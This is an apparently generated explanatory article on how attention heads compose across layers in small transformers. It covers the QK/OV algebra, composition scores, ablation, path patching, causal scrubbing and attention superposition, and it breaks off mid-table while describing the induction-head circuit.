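# How attention heads compose across layers in small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks

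## What it means for attention heads to compose across layers

A transformer is the type of neural network used in current language models. It passes a sequence of symbols through a stack of layers and returns a prediction, such as the next symbol. Attention heads are the units that carry information from one place in the sequence to another. Each layer has one or more heads, which work in parallel and can't use each other's results. A head in a later layer, however, takes its input from a running sum that includes the output of every head in the earlier layers. Two heads compose when the later one actually uses the earlier one's output, and together they can compute things that neither could compute alone.

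The study of such mechanisms is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithm a network runs by examining its trained weights. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic worked out the algebra of composition for attention-only transformers with at most two layers. They say that most of the mathematics was not new and that their contribution was using it to analyze models. Later work on small models has largely kept their vocabulary.

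### The parts of a small transformer

The input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A language model's vocabulary has around 50,000 tokens, mostly words and pieces of words, while a model that only judges brackets needs only a handful. A lookup table called the embedding turns each token into a vector. The attention calculation itself doesn't distinguish between positions, so the model also needs information about position, which many small models supply by adding a position vector to each token's vector.

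The residual stream is the vector that the model keeps at each position. It starts as the embedding, and each layer reads from it and adds its result back. At any depth, the vector therefore equals the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added, and an earlier contribution stays in place unless a later component adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and layers pass information to each other only through it. The stream is 768 numbers wide in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI language model, and eight wide in some models for algorithmic tasks.

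Two types of layer usually alternate. An attention layer runs its heads in parallel and adds up their outputs. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) applies a non-linear function to each position's vector separately, so it moves no information between positions. An attention-only transformer has no MLPs. Most models also apply LayerNorm, which brings the vectors to a common scale, each time a layer reads from the stream. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final state of the stream into logits, one raw score for each possible answer. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum.

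### One head as two operations

An attention head multiplies the residual stream at each position by the weight matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ to get a query, a key and a value. The attention score for a destination position $i$ and a source position $j$ is the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$. For each destination, a softmax over all the sources turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The matrix of these weights is the attention pattern, $A$. The head then averages the values using the weights for $i$, multiplies the average by the output matrix $W_O$ and adds the result to the stream at $i$. In models that generate text, a mask removes every source that comes after the destination. Models that only classify a finished sequence often omit the mask.

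A head's attention weights must add up to one, so the head has to attend somewhere even when no position matches. In many models, it then attends to a special token at the start, which serves as a resting position. Elhage and colleagues note that the value vector there tends to be small, so the head adds little to the residual stream.

Queries, keys and values are only intermediate results. The four matrices enter the calculation in two products, $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, and with $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$ the whole head fits in one line (leaving out a constant divisor in the score):

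$$s_{ij} = x_i^T\, W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j(s_{ij}), \qquad \mathrm{out}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

The product $W_{QK}$ is the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The product $W_{OV}$ is the OV circuit, which determines what the head moves from there. Elhage and colleagues apply these names to longer products that run from token to token, such as $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, where $W_E$ is the embedding and $W_U$ is the unembedding. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, calls those longer products the full circuits and uses "QK circuit" and "OV circuit" for $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ alone.

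Because of this split, the destination token influences how much weight each source gets but not what the head copies from a given source. Elhage and colleagues found one-layer language models in which a single head raised the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Such a head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its effect is the product of two functions, one of "keep" and the current token and the other of "keep" and the next token. Patterns in which an earlier token and the current one together make a particular next token more likely are called skip-trigrams.

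### The attention score of a second-layer head

Layers and heads are conventionally numbered from zero, so head 1.0 is head 0 of layer 1. In layer 0, the residual stream at position $i$ contains only the embedding $e_i$. A layer-0 attention score therefore depends only on two tokens and their positions, not on the tokens next to them.

In layer 1 this restriction goes away. Take a model with two heads per layer, and write $a_i^{0.0}$ and $a_i^{0.1}$ for what the two layer-0 heads have added at position $i$. Head 1.0 then reads $e_i + a_i^{0.0} + a_i^{0.1}$, both at the destination and at the source, and its score is

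$$s_{ij} = \left(e_i + a_i^{0.0} + a_i^{0.1}\right)^T W_{QK}^{1.0} \left(e_j + a_j^{0.0} + a_j^{0.1}\right)$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives nine terms, which fall into four groups.

| Group | Query side (destination) | Key side (source) | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | embedding | embedding | 1 |
| Q-composition | output of 0.0 or 0.1 | embedding | 2 |
| K-composition | embedding | output of 0.0 or 0.1 | 2 |
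| Both at once | output of 0.0 or 0.1 | output of 0.0 or 0.1 | 4 |

In Q-composition, an earlier head's output changes a later head's query, and so what that query matches. In K-composition, it changes the later head's keys, and so which positions match the query. In V-composition, the earlier output doesn't change the attention scores but is part of the information the later head moves. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) states the same definitions geometrically. A head composes with an earlier one through its query, key or value matrix when that matrix reads a subspace of the residual stream that the earlier head has affected.

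Suppose, for example, that head 0.0 attends from every position to the previous one and copies the token there. In the sequence p q r, the residual stream at the last position then holds the token r and the information that q preceded it. With Q-composition, head 1.0 at that position can use q to build its query and attend to other places where q occurs. With K-composition, the information about q is in the key, so a later position whose query matches q will attend to r, the token that follows q. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, use K-composition in this way. With V-composition, head 1.0 attends to r for some unrelated reason and copies the information about q from that position.

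The query always comes from the destination token and the key and value from the source token, which is the quickest way to tell Q-, K- and V-composition apart in practice. Nanda illustrates this with the phrase "The Eiffel Tower is located in". If an earlier component has stored at "in" the information that the previous word was "located", and a later head uses it to form a query for places, that is Q-composition. If an earlier component has marked "Tower" as the end of a proper noun, and a later head attends to "Tower" because of that mark, that is K-composition. Moving the fact that the tower is in Paris from "Tower" to "in" is V-composition. The example is a teaching aid, not a measured circuit, but the same division applies to symbolic tasks.

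Elhage and colleagues describe a use for the four terms with a head on both sides. Some two-layer models have one layer-0 head that attends to the previous token and another that attends slightly further back. When the query uses the first head's output and the key uses the second's, a layer-1 head can compare the token before the destination with the token two places before the source. This lets it match on a longer stretch of context than K-composition alone allows.

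If a model adds position vectors to the stream, each $e_i$ is a token part plus a position part, which increases the number of terms further. The direct term, for example, splits into four. Heads can then copy position from one place to another like any other content, and a later head can use the position it received to compute where to attend. The models of Elhage and colleagues feed position only into the queries and keys, so their heads have no position vector to copy.

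### The paths to the logits

The same multiplication works on the output. The logits at position $i$ are $W_U$ times the final stream, and the final stream is the embedding plus what four heads have added. The two heads of layer 1 draw their values from a stream that is in turn a sum of three parts. Written out, with $h$ for a head in layer 0 and $g$ for a head in layer 1, the logits are

$$W_U e_i \;+\; \sum_h \sum_k A^h_{ik}\, W_U W^h_{OV}\, e_k \;+\; \sum_g \sum_k A^g_{ik}\, W_U W^g_{OV}\, e_k \;+\; \sum_{g,h} \sum_k (A^g A^h)_{ik}\, W_U W^g_{OV} W^h_{OV}\, e_k$$

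This rewriting is called the path expansion. It has nine paths: one direct path, two through a single head in layer 0, two through a single head in layer 1, and four through one head in each layer. The direct path doesn't move information between positions, so in a language model it can only represent which token tends to follow the current one. Each single-head path moves information between positions once.

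The last four are virtual attention heads, and they are where V-composition appears. If head $h$ has moved information from $k$ to $j$, and head $g$ then attends from $i$ to $j$, $g$ can move that information on to $i$. Summing over all the intermediate positions $j$ gives the matrix product of the two attention patterns. Each row of this product has non-negative weights that sum to one, so the product is itself an attention pattern. The two OV circuits also multiply into one OV matrix, so the result has the same form as a single head. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token make a virtual head that attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often saw previous-token heads in their models but no heads attending two tokens back, and they suggest that virtual heads may make such heads unnecessary.

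A virtual head has no weights of its own, so training cannot adjust it without also changing the two heads it consists of. With 12 heads per layer, the usual number in the models of Elhage and colleagues, a two-layer model has 24 real heads and 144 virtual ones. The number of virtual heads grows with the square of the depth for pairs and with the cube for triples. But Elhage and colleagues found that virtual heads contributed little in the two-layer language model they examined, and expected them to contribute more in larger models.

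Q- and K-composition do not appear among the nine paths to the logits because they act through the factors $A^g$, which the expansion takes as given. A path that runs through head 1.0 alone can therefore depend entirely on layer 0, since head 1.0 may need what a layer-0 head wrote at a position in order to attend there. Ranking the nine paths by size does not reveal this dependence, which is the main mechanism in several of the small models whose circuits researchers have traced.

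### Why changes to the pattern do not reduce to another head

Elhage and colleagues illustrate the difference with a thought experiment in which they run the model once, record every attention pattern, and then run it again with those patterns held fixed. The second run is a linear function of the tokens, and every V-composed pair of heads reduces to a product of matrices, as above. The non-linear part of an attention-only model is how it computes the patterns, and this is the part that Q- and K-composition affect.

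The softmax prevents the reduction because the nine terms add up in the scores but not in the attention weights. Suppose a destination has two possible sources with equal scores, so that each gets a weight of 0.50. A K-composition term that adds 2 to one source's score raises its weight to 0.88. If the direct term had already put that source 2 ahead, the same K-composition term would raise its weight from 0.88 to 0.98. The increase is 38 percentage points in the first case and 10 in the second. Because the K-composition term has no fixed share of the attention pattern, no separate head could replace it. We can still calculate exactly how much each term adds to a score, and most analyses of small models work at that level.

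*An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) expands the entire two-layer model layer by layer, without separating the heads, into ten terms. Three involve no composition, three involve Q-, K- or V-composition alone, and four combine two or three kinds. Two of the ten terms are the embedding and the layer-0 output, and the other eight arise because the query, key and value inputs of layer 1 can each come from either source. The paper acknowledges that the softmax makes the sum not strictly true, but considers the operation close enough to linear for the expansion to help. The ten terms correctly show which parts of the model can interact, but the approximation is weakest for a head that puts nearly all its weight on one position, because the softmax is almost flat there and a large change in the score may change nothing.

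Without composition, depth would add very little. Suppose the query, key and value matrices of layer 1 all return zero on everything that layer 0 wrote. Eight of the nine score terms and all four virtual heads then vanish, leaving the direct path and four independent heads. Elhage and colleagues conclude that such a two-layer model is a one-layer model with extra heads. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, similarly notes that a model with two layers of one head each would, without composition, amount to a single layer of two heads writing to separate halves of the stream.

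Whether heads can avoid interacting depends on how many dimensions the stream has relative to the heads. In ordinary language models, each head reads and writes between a tenth and a hundredth of the stream's dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues infer that heads can easily avoid interacting. The tensor-notation paper qualifies this in a footnote, because the heads of one layer together usually span about as many dimensions as the stream. In GPT-2 Small, for example, 12 heads of 64 dimensions make up all 768. If each head writes a sizeable amount, some must therefore overlap with heads in the previous layer. Very small models have even less room, and each head in Adhikari's two-layer model has eight dimensions in a stream of eight.

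Some overlap is thus normal, and all nine terms exist in every such model, even if some are small. Nanda admits that this makes composition a somewhat fuzzy notion, because every earlier output is part of a later head's input, while the word is meant for the part that the later head uses. Saying that two heads compose is an empirical claim about which terms are large and which of them affect the answer. Researchers support it with composition scores computed from the weights and with ablations.

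### LayerNorm and MLPs

LayerNorm is one of two components that complicate the algebra. It subtracts the mean from the vector at each position, divides by the vector's standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. Only the division is non-linear. Elhage and colleagues fold the other steps into the neighbouring weights and treat the division as a factor that rescales every path passing through that point.

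LayerNorm causes few problems for analyzing the attention score, because all nine terms for a given pair of positions are divided by the same number. Their proportions stay the same, although the divisor changes from one source position to the next. LayerNorm makes paths to the logits harder to analyze, because a path through two layers passes through more LayerNorms than the direct path does. Elhage and colleagues warn that paths through different sets of layers are not easy to compare. Some researchers avoid this problem by training models without LayerNorm; Adhikari leaves out both LayerNorm and the MLPs.

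An MLP is the greater obstacle. The expansion can be carried up to the input of the MLP's non-linear function, and from the last MLP's output to the logits, but not through the function itself. Heads on either side of an MLP may compose through it, and no product of their weight matrices captures that connection. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024) reports this difficulty in a small model with MLPs. It reads an early head's weights directly, but the same analysis became intractable in later layers, where the evidence had to come from interventions on the running model.

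### Small models and exactly defined tasks

Even where the algebra is exact, a language model's large vocabulary makes the result hard to understand. With 50,000 tokens, the full OV circuit of one head is a table of 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues say that no algorithmic mystery is left in their one-layer models, but they compare this to understanding an enormous linear regression, where one can look up any entry but can't hold the whole in mind. Adhikari's models have a vocabulary of eight tokens, so the table has 64 entries, few enough to print and read.

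Using an algorithmic task makes a model easier to study, as much as keeping it small does. A short rule gives the right answer for a palindrome, a string of brackets or a count of symbols, whereas nobody can write down the right answer to every input in next-word prediction. Researchers can therefore check every output, and they can change a single token knowing whether the answer should change, which makes interventions on individual heads much easier to interpret. In Adhikari's task, which is to name whichever of two names was not repeated, there are only 60 possible inputs (six names for the first place, five for the second and two orders), and every training batch contained all of them. Because no inputs were held out, a model could reach perfect accuracy either by learning the rule or by memorising 60 answers, and researchers can tell which only by inspecting the weights.

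The findings may not fully carry over to large models. Elhage and colleagues report that the induction heads in their two-layer models have counterparts in much larger ones, but Adhikari argues that a model trained for many purposes at once may have more complicated machinery for a task than the task requires. A circuit found in a small model shows one way a transformer can solve the problem, and a language model may well solve it differently.

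Several of the most closely studied models began as puzzles. Callum McDougall's *Monthly Algorithmic Problems in Mech Interp* (2023) collects puzzles he set to accompany the interpretability chapter of ARENA, a training programme for engineers who want to work on AI safety. Each puzzle is a small transformer trained on one task, and solvers have to work out how the model performs it. The tasks for August to November 2023 were finding the first unique character, addition, sorting a list and cumulative sums, followed by a Caesar cipher in January.

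Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, from David Bau's group at Northeastern University, revived the format in 2026 and credits McDougall's series as its inspiration. Each puzzle comes with the trained weights, a starter notebook and the training code. In one puzzle, the model has to find the maximum of a list of numbers. It has two versions, a one-layer transformer for single-digit numbers and a two-layer transformer for two-digit numbers whose digits are separate tokens. In the other puzzle, the model sees ten tokens from a vocabulary of ten symbols and has to predict how many distinct symbols occur. There are ten billion possible inputs, too many to check by hand as one can with Adhikari's 60, but the rule still determines the correct answer for each. The series paused from June to August 2026, and the next puzzle was announced for September.

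## How composition between heads is measured and tested

Any two heads in different layers interact to some degree, so researchers have to find the pairs that interact strongly and then check whether the model's answer depends on them. They can find the pairs from the trained weights alone, but to check them they have to run the model and change something inside it.

### The composition score

To compare an earlier head $h$ with a later head $g$, Elhage and colleagues multiply the matrix with which $g$ reads the residual stream by the OV circuit of $h$. They take the Frobenius norm of the product (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and divide it by the norms of the two matrices:

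$$C_Q=\frac{\|(W_{QK}^{g})^T W_{OV}^{h}\|_F}{\|W_{QK}^{g}\|_F\,\|W_{OV}^{h}\|_F},\qquad C_K=\frac{\|W_{QK}^{g} W_{OV}^{h}\|_F}{\|W_{QK}^{g}\|_F\,\|W_{OV}^{h}\|_F},\qquad C_V=\frac{\|W_{OV}^{g} W_{OV}^{h}\|_F}{\|W_{OV}^{g}\|_F\,\|W_{OV}^{h}\|_F}$$

The Q and K scores differ only in the transpose, which determines whether the output of $h$ is multiplied into the query side or the key side of $g$.

The score is easiest to understand for heads of rank one, which read and write a single direction each. Let $h$ read direction $r$ and write direction $w$, so that $W_{OV}^h = w r^T$. Let the query of $g$ read direction $q$ and its key read direction $k$, so that $W_{QK}^g = q k^T$. The product for K-composition is then

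$$q k^T w r^T = (k\cdot w)\, q r^T$$

The norm of the product is $|k\cdot w|$ times the lengths of $q$ and $r$. Dividing by the lengths of all four vectors leaves $|k\cdot w| / (\|k\|\|w\|)$, the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the direction written, $w$, and the direction read, $k$. The K score is 1 if the two directions are parallel and 0 if they are perpendicular. The Q score compares $w$ with $q$ in the same way.

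Real heads read and write many directions. A singular value decomposition splits a head's matrix into rank-one parts, each with a strength (its singular value). The squared composition score is an average of squared cosines over all pairs of parts, one from each head, weighted toward the stronger parts. Pairs that don't match bring the average down, so heads of high rank get low scores. Two heads that share 64 equally strong directions score only 0.125, because each direction matches one of the other head's 64 and is perpendicular to the rest.

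### The score expected by chance

Two unrelated heads still score above zero. The squared cosines between a vector and $d$ perpendicular axes add up to one, so for a random direction in a stream of width $d$, each averages $1/d$. The squared score is an average of squared cosines, so its expected value is also $1/d$, whatever the rank of the heads. A typical chance score is therefore about $1/\sqrt{d}$. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) derives an average overlap for random subspaces that works out to the same value.

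The chance level is 0.036 in GPT-2 Small, which has width 768, but 0.18 at width 32 and 0.35 at width 8. A score of 0.2 would be far above chance in GPT-2 Small, but it would not be evidence of composition at the two smaller widths. Scores for individual pairs also vary around the chance level, especially at low rank. At width 32, about one in twenty random pairs of rank-one heads would score above 0.35. Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shapes before reporting a score.

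Two heads can also score at the chance level even when the later one reads the earlier one's output. A later head that reads every direction of the stream equally strongly scores exactly $1/\sqrt{d}$ with every earlier head, although it reads everything they write. This can matter in models as small as Adhikari's, where a head has as many dimensions as the stream.

### The correction to the first composition diagram

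Elhage and colleagues originally published a diagram of their two-layer language model in which the only composition was K-composition between one layer-0 head and several layer-1 heads. They later found a bug in the library used to compute it. To speed up the computation, the library's code moved factors from one end of a matrix product to the other, which preserves the trace and the non-zero eigenvalues but not the Frobenius norm.

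In the rank-one case, the correct norm for K-composition is $|k\cdot w|\,\|q\|\,\|r\|$, but the library computed $|k\cdot w|\,|q\cdot r|$. The faulty value was large only if the heads K-composed and the later head's query read the same direction as the earlier head's value. Induction heads meet both conditions because they compare the current token with a token that the earlier head has copied. The bug therefore made their composition stand out and suppressed the measured values for most other kinds.

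K-composition with the previous-token head remains in the corrected diagram and is as important as before. But two of the induction heads also rely on a layer-0 head that attends to the last several tokens, and Elhage and colleagues now say that the model contains more composition than it first appeared to. No other diagram in the paper changed.

### What the weights leave out

A composition score measures how strongly the weights connect two heads, not how often the model uses the connection. An earlier head may write strongly in a direction only for tokens it never attends to in practice. Two earlier heads may each score highly with a later head but write opposite vectors that cancel. A K-composition term may also add the same amount to the attention score of every source position, which leaves the attention pattern unchanged after the softmax.

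The score also ignores LayerNorm, which shrinks one head's contribution when other components write a lot at the same position. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that routine preprocessing to simplify a model's weights changes the score substantially.

The composition score has worked reasonably well in small models and poorly in larger ones. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, tested it in GPT-2 Small on pairs of heads that earlier experiments had shown to interact. These pairs did not reliably score higher than random ones. The results improved greatly when they split one head of each pair into its rank-one parts and scored each part separately. For instance, one part of head 8.6 scored far higher with head 9.9 than the other 63 parts did, at five standard deviations above the average.

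Merullo and colleagues then tested whether these parts mattered. In sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", head 9.9 copies a name to the output. Head 8.6 is one of several heads that change head 9.9's query so that head 9.9 attends less to John. They measured this effect by subtracting head 9.9's attention to John from its attention to Mary. Deleting the single highest-scoring part of one of these query-changing heads generally lowered the difference by 7 to 14%, though it had little effect for one of the four heads. They found narrow channels of this kind for Q- and V-composition but not for K-composition.

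Yamagiwa and colleagues' projection kernel ignores the strengths and measures only how far the subspace one head writes to overlaps with the subspace another reads from. They ranked pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small by each measure and checked how well the ranking picked out the 36 of 144 heads in the known circuit for this task. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the kernel scored 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. A random ranking would score roughly 0.25, since a quarter of the heads are in the circuit. Both measures may do better on circuits for other tasks.

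Neither measure has a sign, so a high value could mean that the later head attends to matching positions or that it avoids them. Elhage and colleagues use the eigenvalues of $W_{QK}^g W_{OV}^h$ to tell the two apart. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) explains why the eigenvalues should be positive for an induction head. The previous-token head turns "this token is X" into "the previous token was X", and an induction head whose current token is X attends to positions carrying that information. The product of the two matrices therefore maps X back to X, so it is roughly diagonal with positive entries. Positive eigenvalues are good evidence that the later head attends to matching positions, but not proof, because a matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive can still have the opposite effect on some tokens.

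### Attributing logits and freezing patterns

Once researchers have a candidate pair of heads, they can use the path expansion to test it on real inputs. They run the model, record the attention patterns and calculate each term in the expansion. They usually use the difference between two answers' logits, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output.

A large term in the expansion shows that the information carried along one path raises the score of the answer, but that path may matter little if another subtracts the same amount. A small term doesn't show that a head is unimportant, because the expansion leaves out Q- and K-composition. Gradient attribution can miss these too. Elhage and colleagues point out that when an induction head puts nearly all its weight on one position, its softmax is saturated and the gradient on the key is small. The method then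 attributes little to the preceding token, although the head needed it to find the position.

Freezing the attention patterns helps separate these influences. Researchers can remove an earlier head twice, once letting the later heads recompute their patterns and once forcing them to use the patterns from the normal run. If the model fails only when the patterns are recomputed, the later heads needed the earlier head's output to find the right positions, which indicates Q- or K-composition. If it fails both times, the earlier head's output is part of the content that reaches the answer, directly or by V-composition. However, the frozen run combines patterns from one state of the model with contents from another, a combination the model might never produce on its own.

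Elhage and colleagues built on this idea to measure all V-composition at once, without computing every virtual head separately. For a two-layer model, the procedure has four runs:

1. Run the model normally and save all attention patterns.
2. Run it again with those patterns forced. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the residual stream in its place. Only the direct path now reaches the logits.
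3. Repeat, saving the new outputs but adding the ones from run 2. Those came from a stream that held only embeddings, so this run includes the direct path and every path through a single head.
4. Repeat with the outputs saved in run 3. This brings back the virtual heads and restores the original logits.

The fall in the loss (the model's prediction error) from run 3 to run 4 measures the contribution of V-composition. It can reveal virtual heads that are negligible individually but matter together. Elhage and colleagues used this method to find that virtual heads contribute little in their two-layer language model. A small fall could also occur because helpful and harmful virtual heads offset each other. A small fall is not evidence against Q- or K-composition, because the attention patterns used in every run already include their effects.

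### Removing a head

Ablation is the most direct intervention. Researchers replace a head's output with zeros (zero ablation) or with its average over a dataset (mean ablation). The choice matters if the output has a large constant part. For example, a head might add 5 along some direction for one class of inputs and 7 for the other. Only the difference of 2 carries information, but later layers may have adapted to a value near 6. Mean ablation removes only the difference, whereas zero ablation also removes the constant and may break the model for reasons unrelated to the task.

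Kadem and Zheng (2026) note in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review of such experiments, that mean ablation lowers the risk of unnatural activations. Some risk remains because the average of two distinct vectors may be a point between them that the model never reaches on any real input.

If ablating a head lowers the model's accuracy, the model needed that head for something. The drop alone doesn't show composition, because the head may have affected the logits directly, and it doesn't identify which later head used the output. A head can also matter even if ablating it doesn't lower accuracy. If two heads do the same job, removing either may change nothing, while removing both destroys the behavior. Later heads may also compensate for a missing earlier head by changing what they do. Kadem and Zheng conclude that a head's importance can depend on which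 other components are present.

### Path patching and causal scrubbing

Path patching, introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), changes what one head sends to another without changing what it sends elsewhere. Researchers record the activations on an original input and on a second input that should have a different answer. They then rerun the original input with the earlier head's output taken from the second input and all other heads frozen at their original outputs, and record the input that reaches the later head. In a final run on the original input, they replace only the later head's input with the recorded one and measure how much the logits change.

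Path patching can test the three kinds of composition separately, because researchers can insert the altered activation at the later head's query, key or value. Freezing the other heads excludes routes through a third head, but the procedure recomputes MLPs and LayerNorm, so an influence through an MLP still counts. A large effect shows that the model's answer depends on the tested route for this pair of inputs. The test can't detect information that the two inputs share, and a second route that carries the same information as the first can hide the effect.

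*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method from testing single paths to testing whole explanations. Each explanation is a hypothesis about which paths matter, and every other path receives a different input. If the hypothesis is right, the output shouldn't change. Zero ablation, mean ablation and substituting a random input from the dataset are different ways to choose the replacement.

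One study tested the usual explanation of induction heads in a two-layer attention-only language model with eight heads per layer. According to this explanation, the query and the value depend only on the token at their own position, and the key depends only on the previous-token head. The study scored the explanation on a scale where 0% means it is as inaccurate as assuming that the two induction heads don't matter, and 100% means it reproduces the model's loss on every example.

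| Input to the induction heads | Initial hypothesis | Refined hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Query | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Key | 53.3% | 55.8% |
| All three together | 28.2% | 48.6% |

The refined hypotheses were based on attention patterns, which showed that several layer-0 heads attend partly to their own position. These heads add a transformed copy of the token there, which the induction heads can read alongside the embedding. Accounting for this copy considerably improved the query and value hypotheses. The refined key hypothesis, which included information only from the immediately preceding token, did barely better than the original. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues inferred that tokens further back also contribute to the key. This fits the corrected diagram of Elhage and colleagues, in which some induction heads also use a layer-0 head that attends to several recent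 tokens.

Such percentages depend on how researchers compute them. If they average each model's loss before comparing the two, examples on which the simplified model does better can cancel those on which it does worse. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn of another problem, especially relevant to algorithmic tasks. If a model is nearly always right and very confident, a random input produces an enormous loss, and even a poor hypothesis looks close to 100% by comparison. They suggest using the loss of a uniform guess as the baseline instead.

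Path patching shows which routes between components matter, but not what information passes along them. Causal scrubbing, developed by Chan and colleagues, also tests hypotheses about that information. Researchers state which property of the input each component's output depends on, such as whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. They then replace that output with the component's output on another randomly chosen input that has the same property. If the model performs as well as before, the hypothesis passes the test. One of the first models tested this way was a small one trained to classify whether brackets are balanced.

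A pass shows that the input differences the hypothesis leaves out didn't matter for average performance. A hypothesis can pass without being the only explanation or even an informative one, since the claim that every component depends on the entire input always passes. A wrong hypothesis can also pass if its errors cancel. Failures are often more useful, because they show that the model uses some distinction the hypothesis left out.

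### Models with known programs

Nobody knows the right explanation of a trained model in advance, so it is hard to tell whether one of these methods has found it. *Tracr* (2023) introduces a compiler that turns a human-readable program into transformer weights. The program determines what each head does, so researchers know which pairs should compose before they compute a score or patch a path. They can count the true connections that a method misses and the false ones it reports.

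Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, used compiled models to test whether a program can be recovered from weights alone. They generated a large set of programs with their compiled weights and trained a second network to do the recovery. This network reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its outputs were functionally equivalent to the original. A large share of the recovered programs therefore gave the right results with different code, so matching a model's behavior does not establish that its mechanism has been recovered, even when the weights are fully visible.

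The experiment tests decompiling, not ablation or path patching, and Thurnherr and Riesen attribute their success partly to the simple form of compiled weights. Training does not necessarily produce such simple weights. Although failure on compiled models indicates a serious problem with a method, a method that works on them may still fail on a trained model in which several functions share a head.

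### Features spread over several heads

All these methods treat the head as the basic unit, and that may be a mistake. An attention feature is a rule for moving a particular piece of information between particular positions. If a model needs more such rules than it has heads, it may spread each rule over several heads and use each head for several rules. Researchers call this attention superposition. A composition score for two heads would then mix several unrelated connections, and ablating one head would damage many functions.

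Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported a toy model trained to combine five attention features into two heads. The researchers generated the training data from the features, each of which had its own attention pattern and OV circuit. The model stored the features in a regular geometric arrangement, but only when the OV circuits were sparse, meaning that most of their entries were zero. The model was given the five attention patterns ready-made, so the experiment shows that two heads can hold five features, but not that ordinary training would produce this result.

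In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for an attention layer in an 18-layer transformer language model. The replacement had 100,000 features, each of which could use a weighted mixture of the layer's attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to one head, the replacement needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. The features also became harder to interpret, often linking tokens that seemed unrelated.

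Features appeared to extend across layers as well. Jermyn and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large set, on the heads of layers 4 and 10. One autoencoder for both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate ones. The researchers call this work preliminary, and their measurements depend on the replacement networks they chose. Still, the result makes it risky to assign one function to each head in a language model. The risk is probably lower in a model with few heads and a task that needs only two or three attention patterns, although the toy model shows that having few heads does not guarantee that each has one function.

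None of this explained why a head attends where it does, which Jermyn and colleagues called their biggest remaining question. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this by multiplying out the attention score, much as the nine-term expansion does for a two-layer model. They wrote the residual stream at the destination and source as sums of features instead of head outputs, so each term of the score pairs one feature on the query side with one on the key side. They also calculated how much each head contributes when a feature at one position activates a feature at another.

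In one example, Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Earlier heads had moved information about "Aunt" to the token "Sally", and later heads attended to that token partly because it carried a feature for names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues suppressed this feature only where it entered the attention scores of the relevant heads, which made up between 3 and 10% of all heads. The model then predicted generic names for aunts. This is K-composition involving many heads, traced through a specific piece of information.

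The same experiment also measured how much other heads compensate. When Kamath and colleagues froze the attention patterns of the heads they weren't changing, altering fewer than half as many heads had the same effect. They suggest that when some heads stop attending to the name, heads in later layers start to do so. An ordinary ablation of one head in such a model could easily make that head look unimportant.

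Attribution to features also improves on the composition score in two ways: a pair of features contributes only if both are active on the input, and its contribution has a sign. In a prompt asking whether a banana is yellow, the combination of "banana" and "yellow" raised the attention scores of one set of heads and lowered those of another, while "banana" and "red" had the opposite effect. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No".

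However, the method explains attention scores rather than attention patterns. A position may receive most of the weight because its own score is high or because something lowered the scores of other positions, and researchers still have to look for the second case by hand. The features are also approximations, and in some examples researchers could not see the next step because the features missed part of the activations. Small algorithmic models often avoid that problem because their few tokens and positions can replace learned features, so researchers can write out every term of the score.

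## Continuing a repeated sequence

When a sequence contains A followed by B and A then appears again, B is often a good prediction. Two composed attention heads can apply this rule to any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. The first, a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it. The second, an induction head, uses that information to find the token that followed A last time.

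### The circuit on A B C A

In this example, a model with one head per layer reads a start token followed by A B C A. Head 0.0 is the previous-token head. At B, it adds $W_{OV}^{0.0}e_A$ to the residual stream, so the stream there contains both the token B and the information that A came before it.

Head 1.0 is the induction head, and its attention score has four terms because either side can use the embedding or the output of head 0.0. The term that makes induction work is the K-composition term, which uses the current token on the query side and the token before the source on the key side:

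$$e_i^T\, W_{QK}^{1.0}\, W_{OV}^{0.0}\, e_{j-1}$$

If the product of the two matrices matches each token with itself, this term is large whenever the token at $i$ equals the token at $j-1$.

| Source token | Token before it | K-composition term |
|---|---|---|
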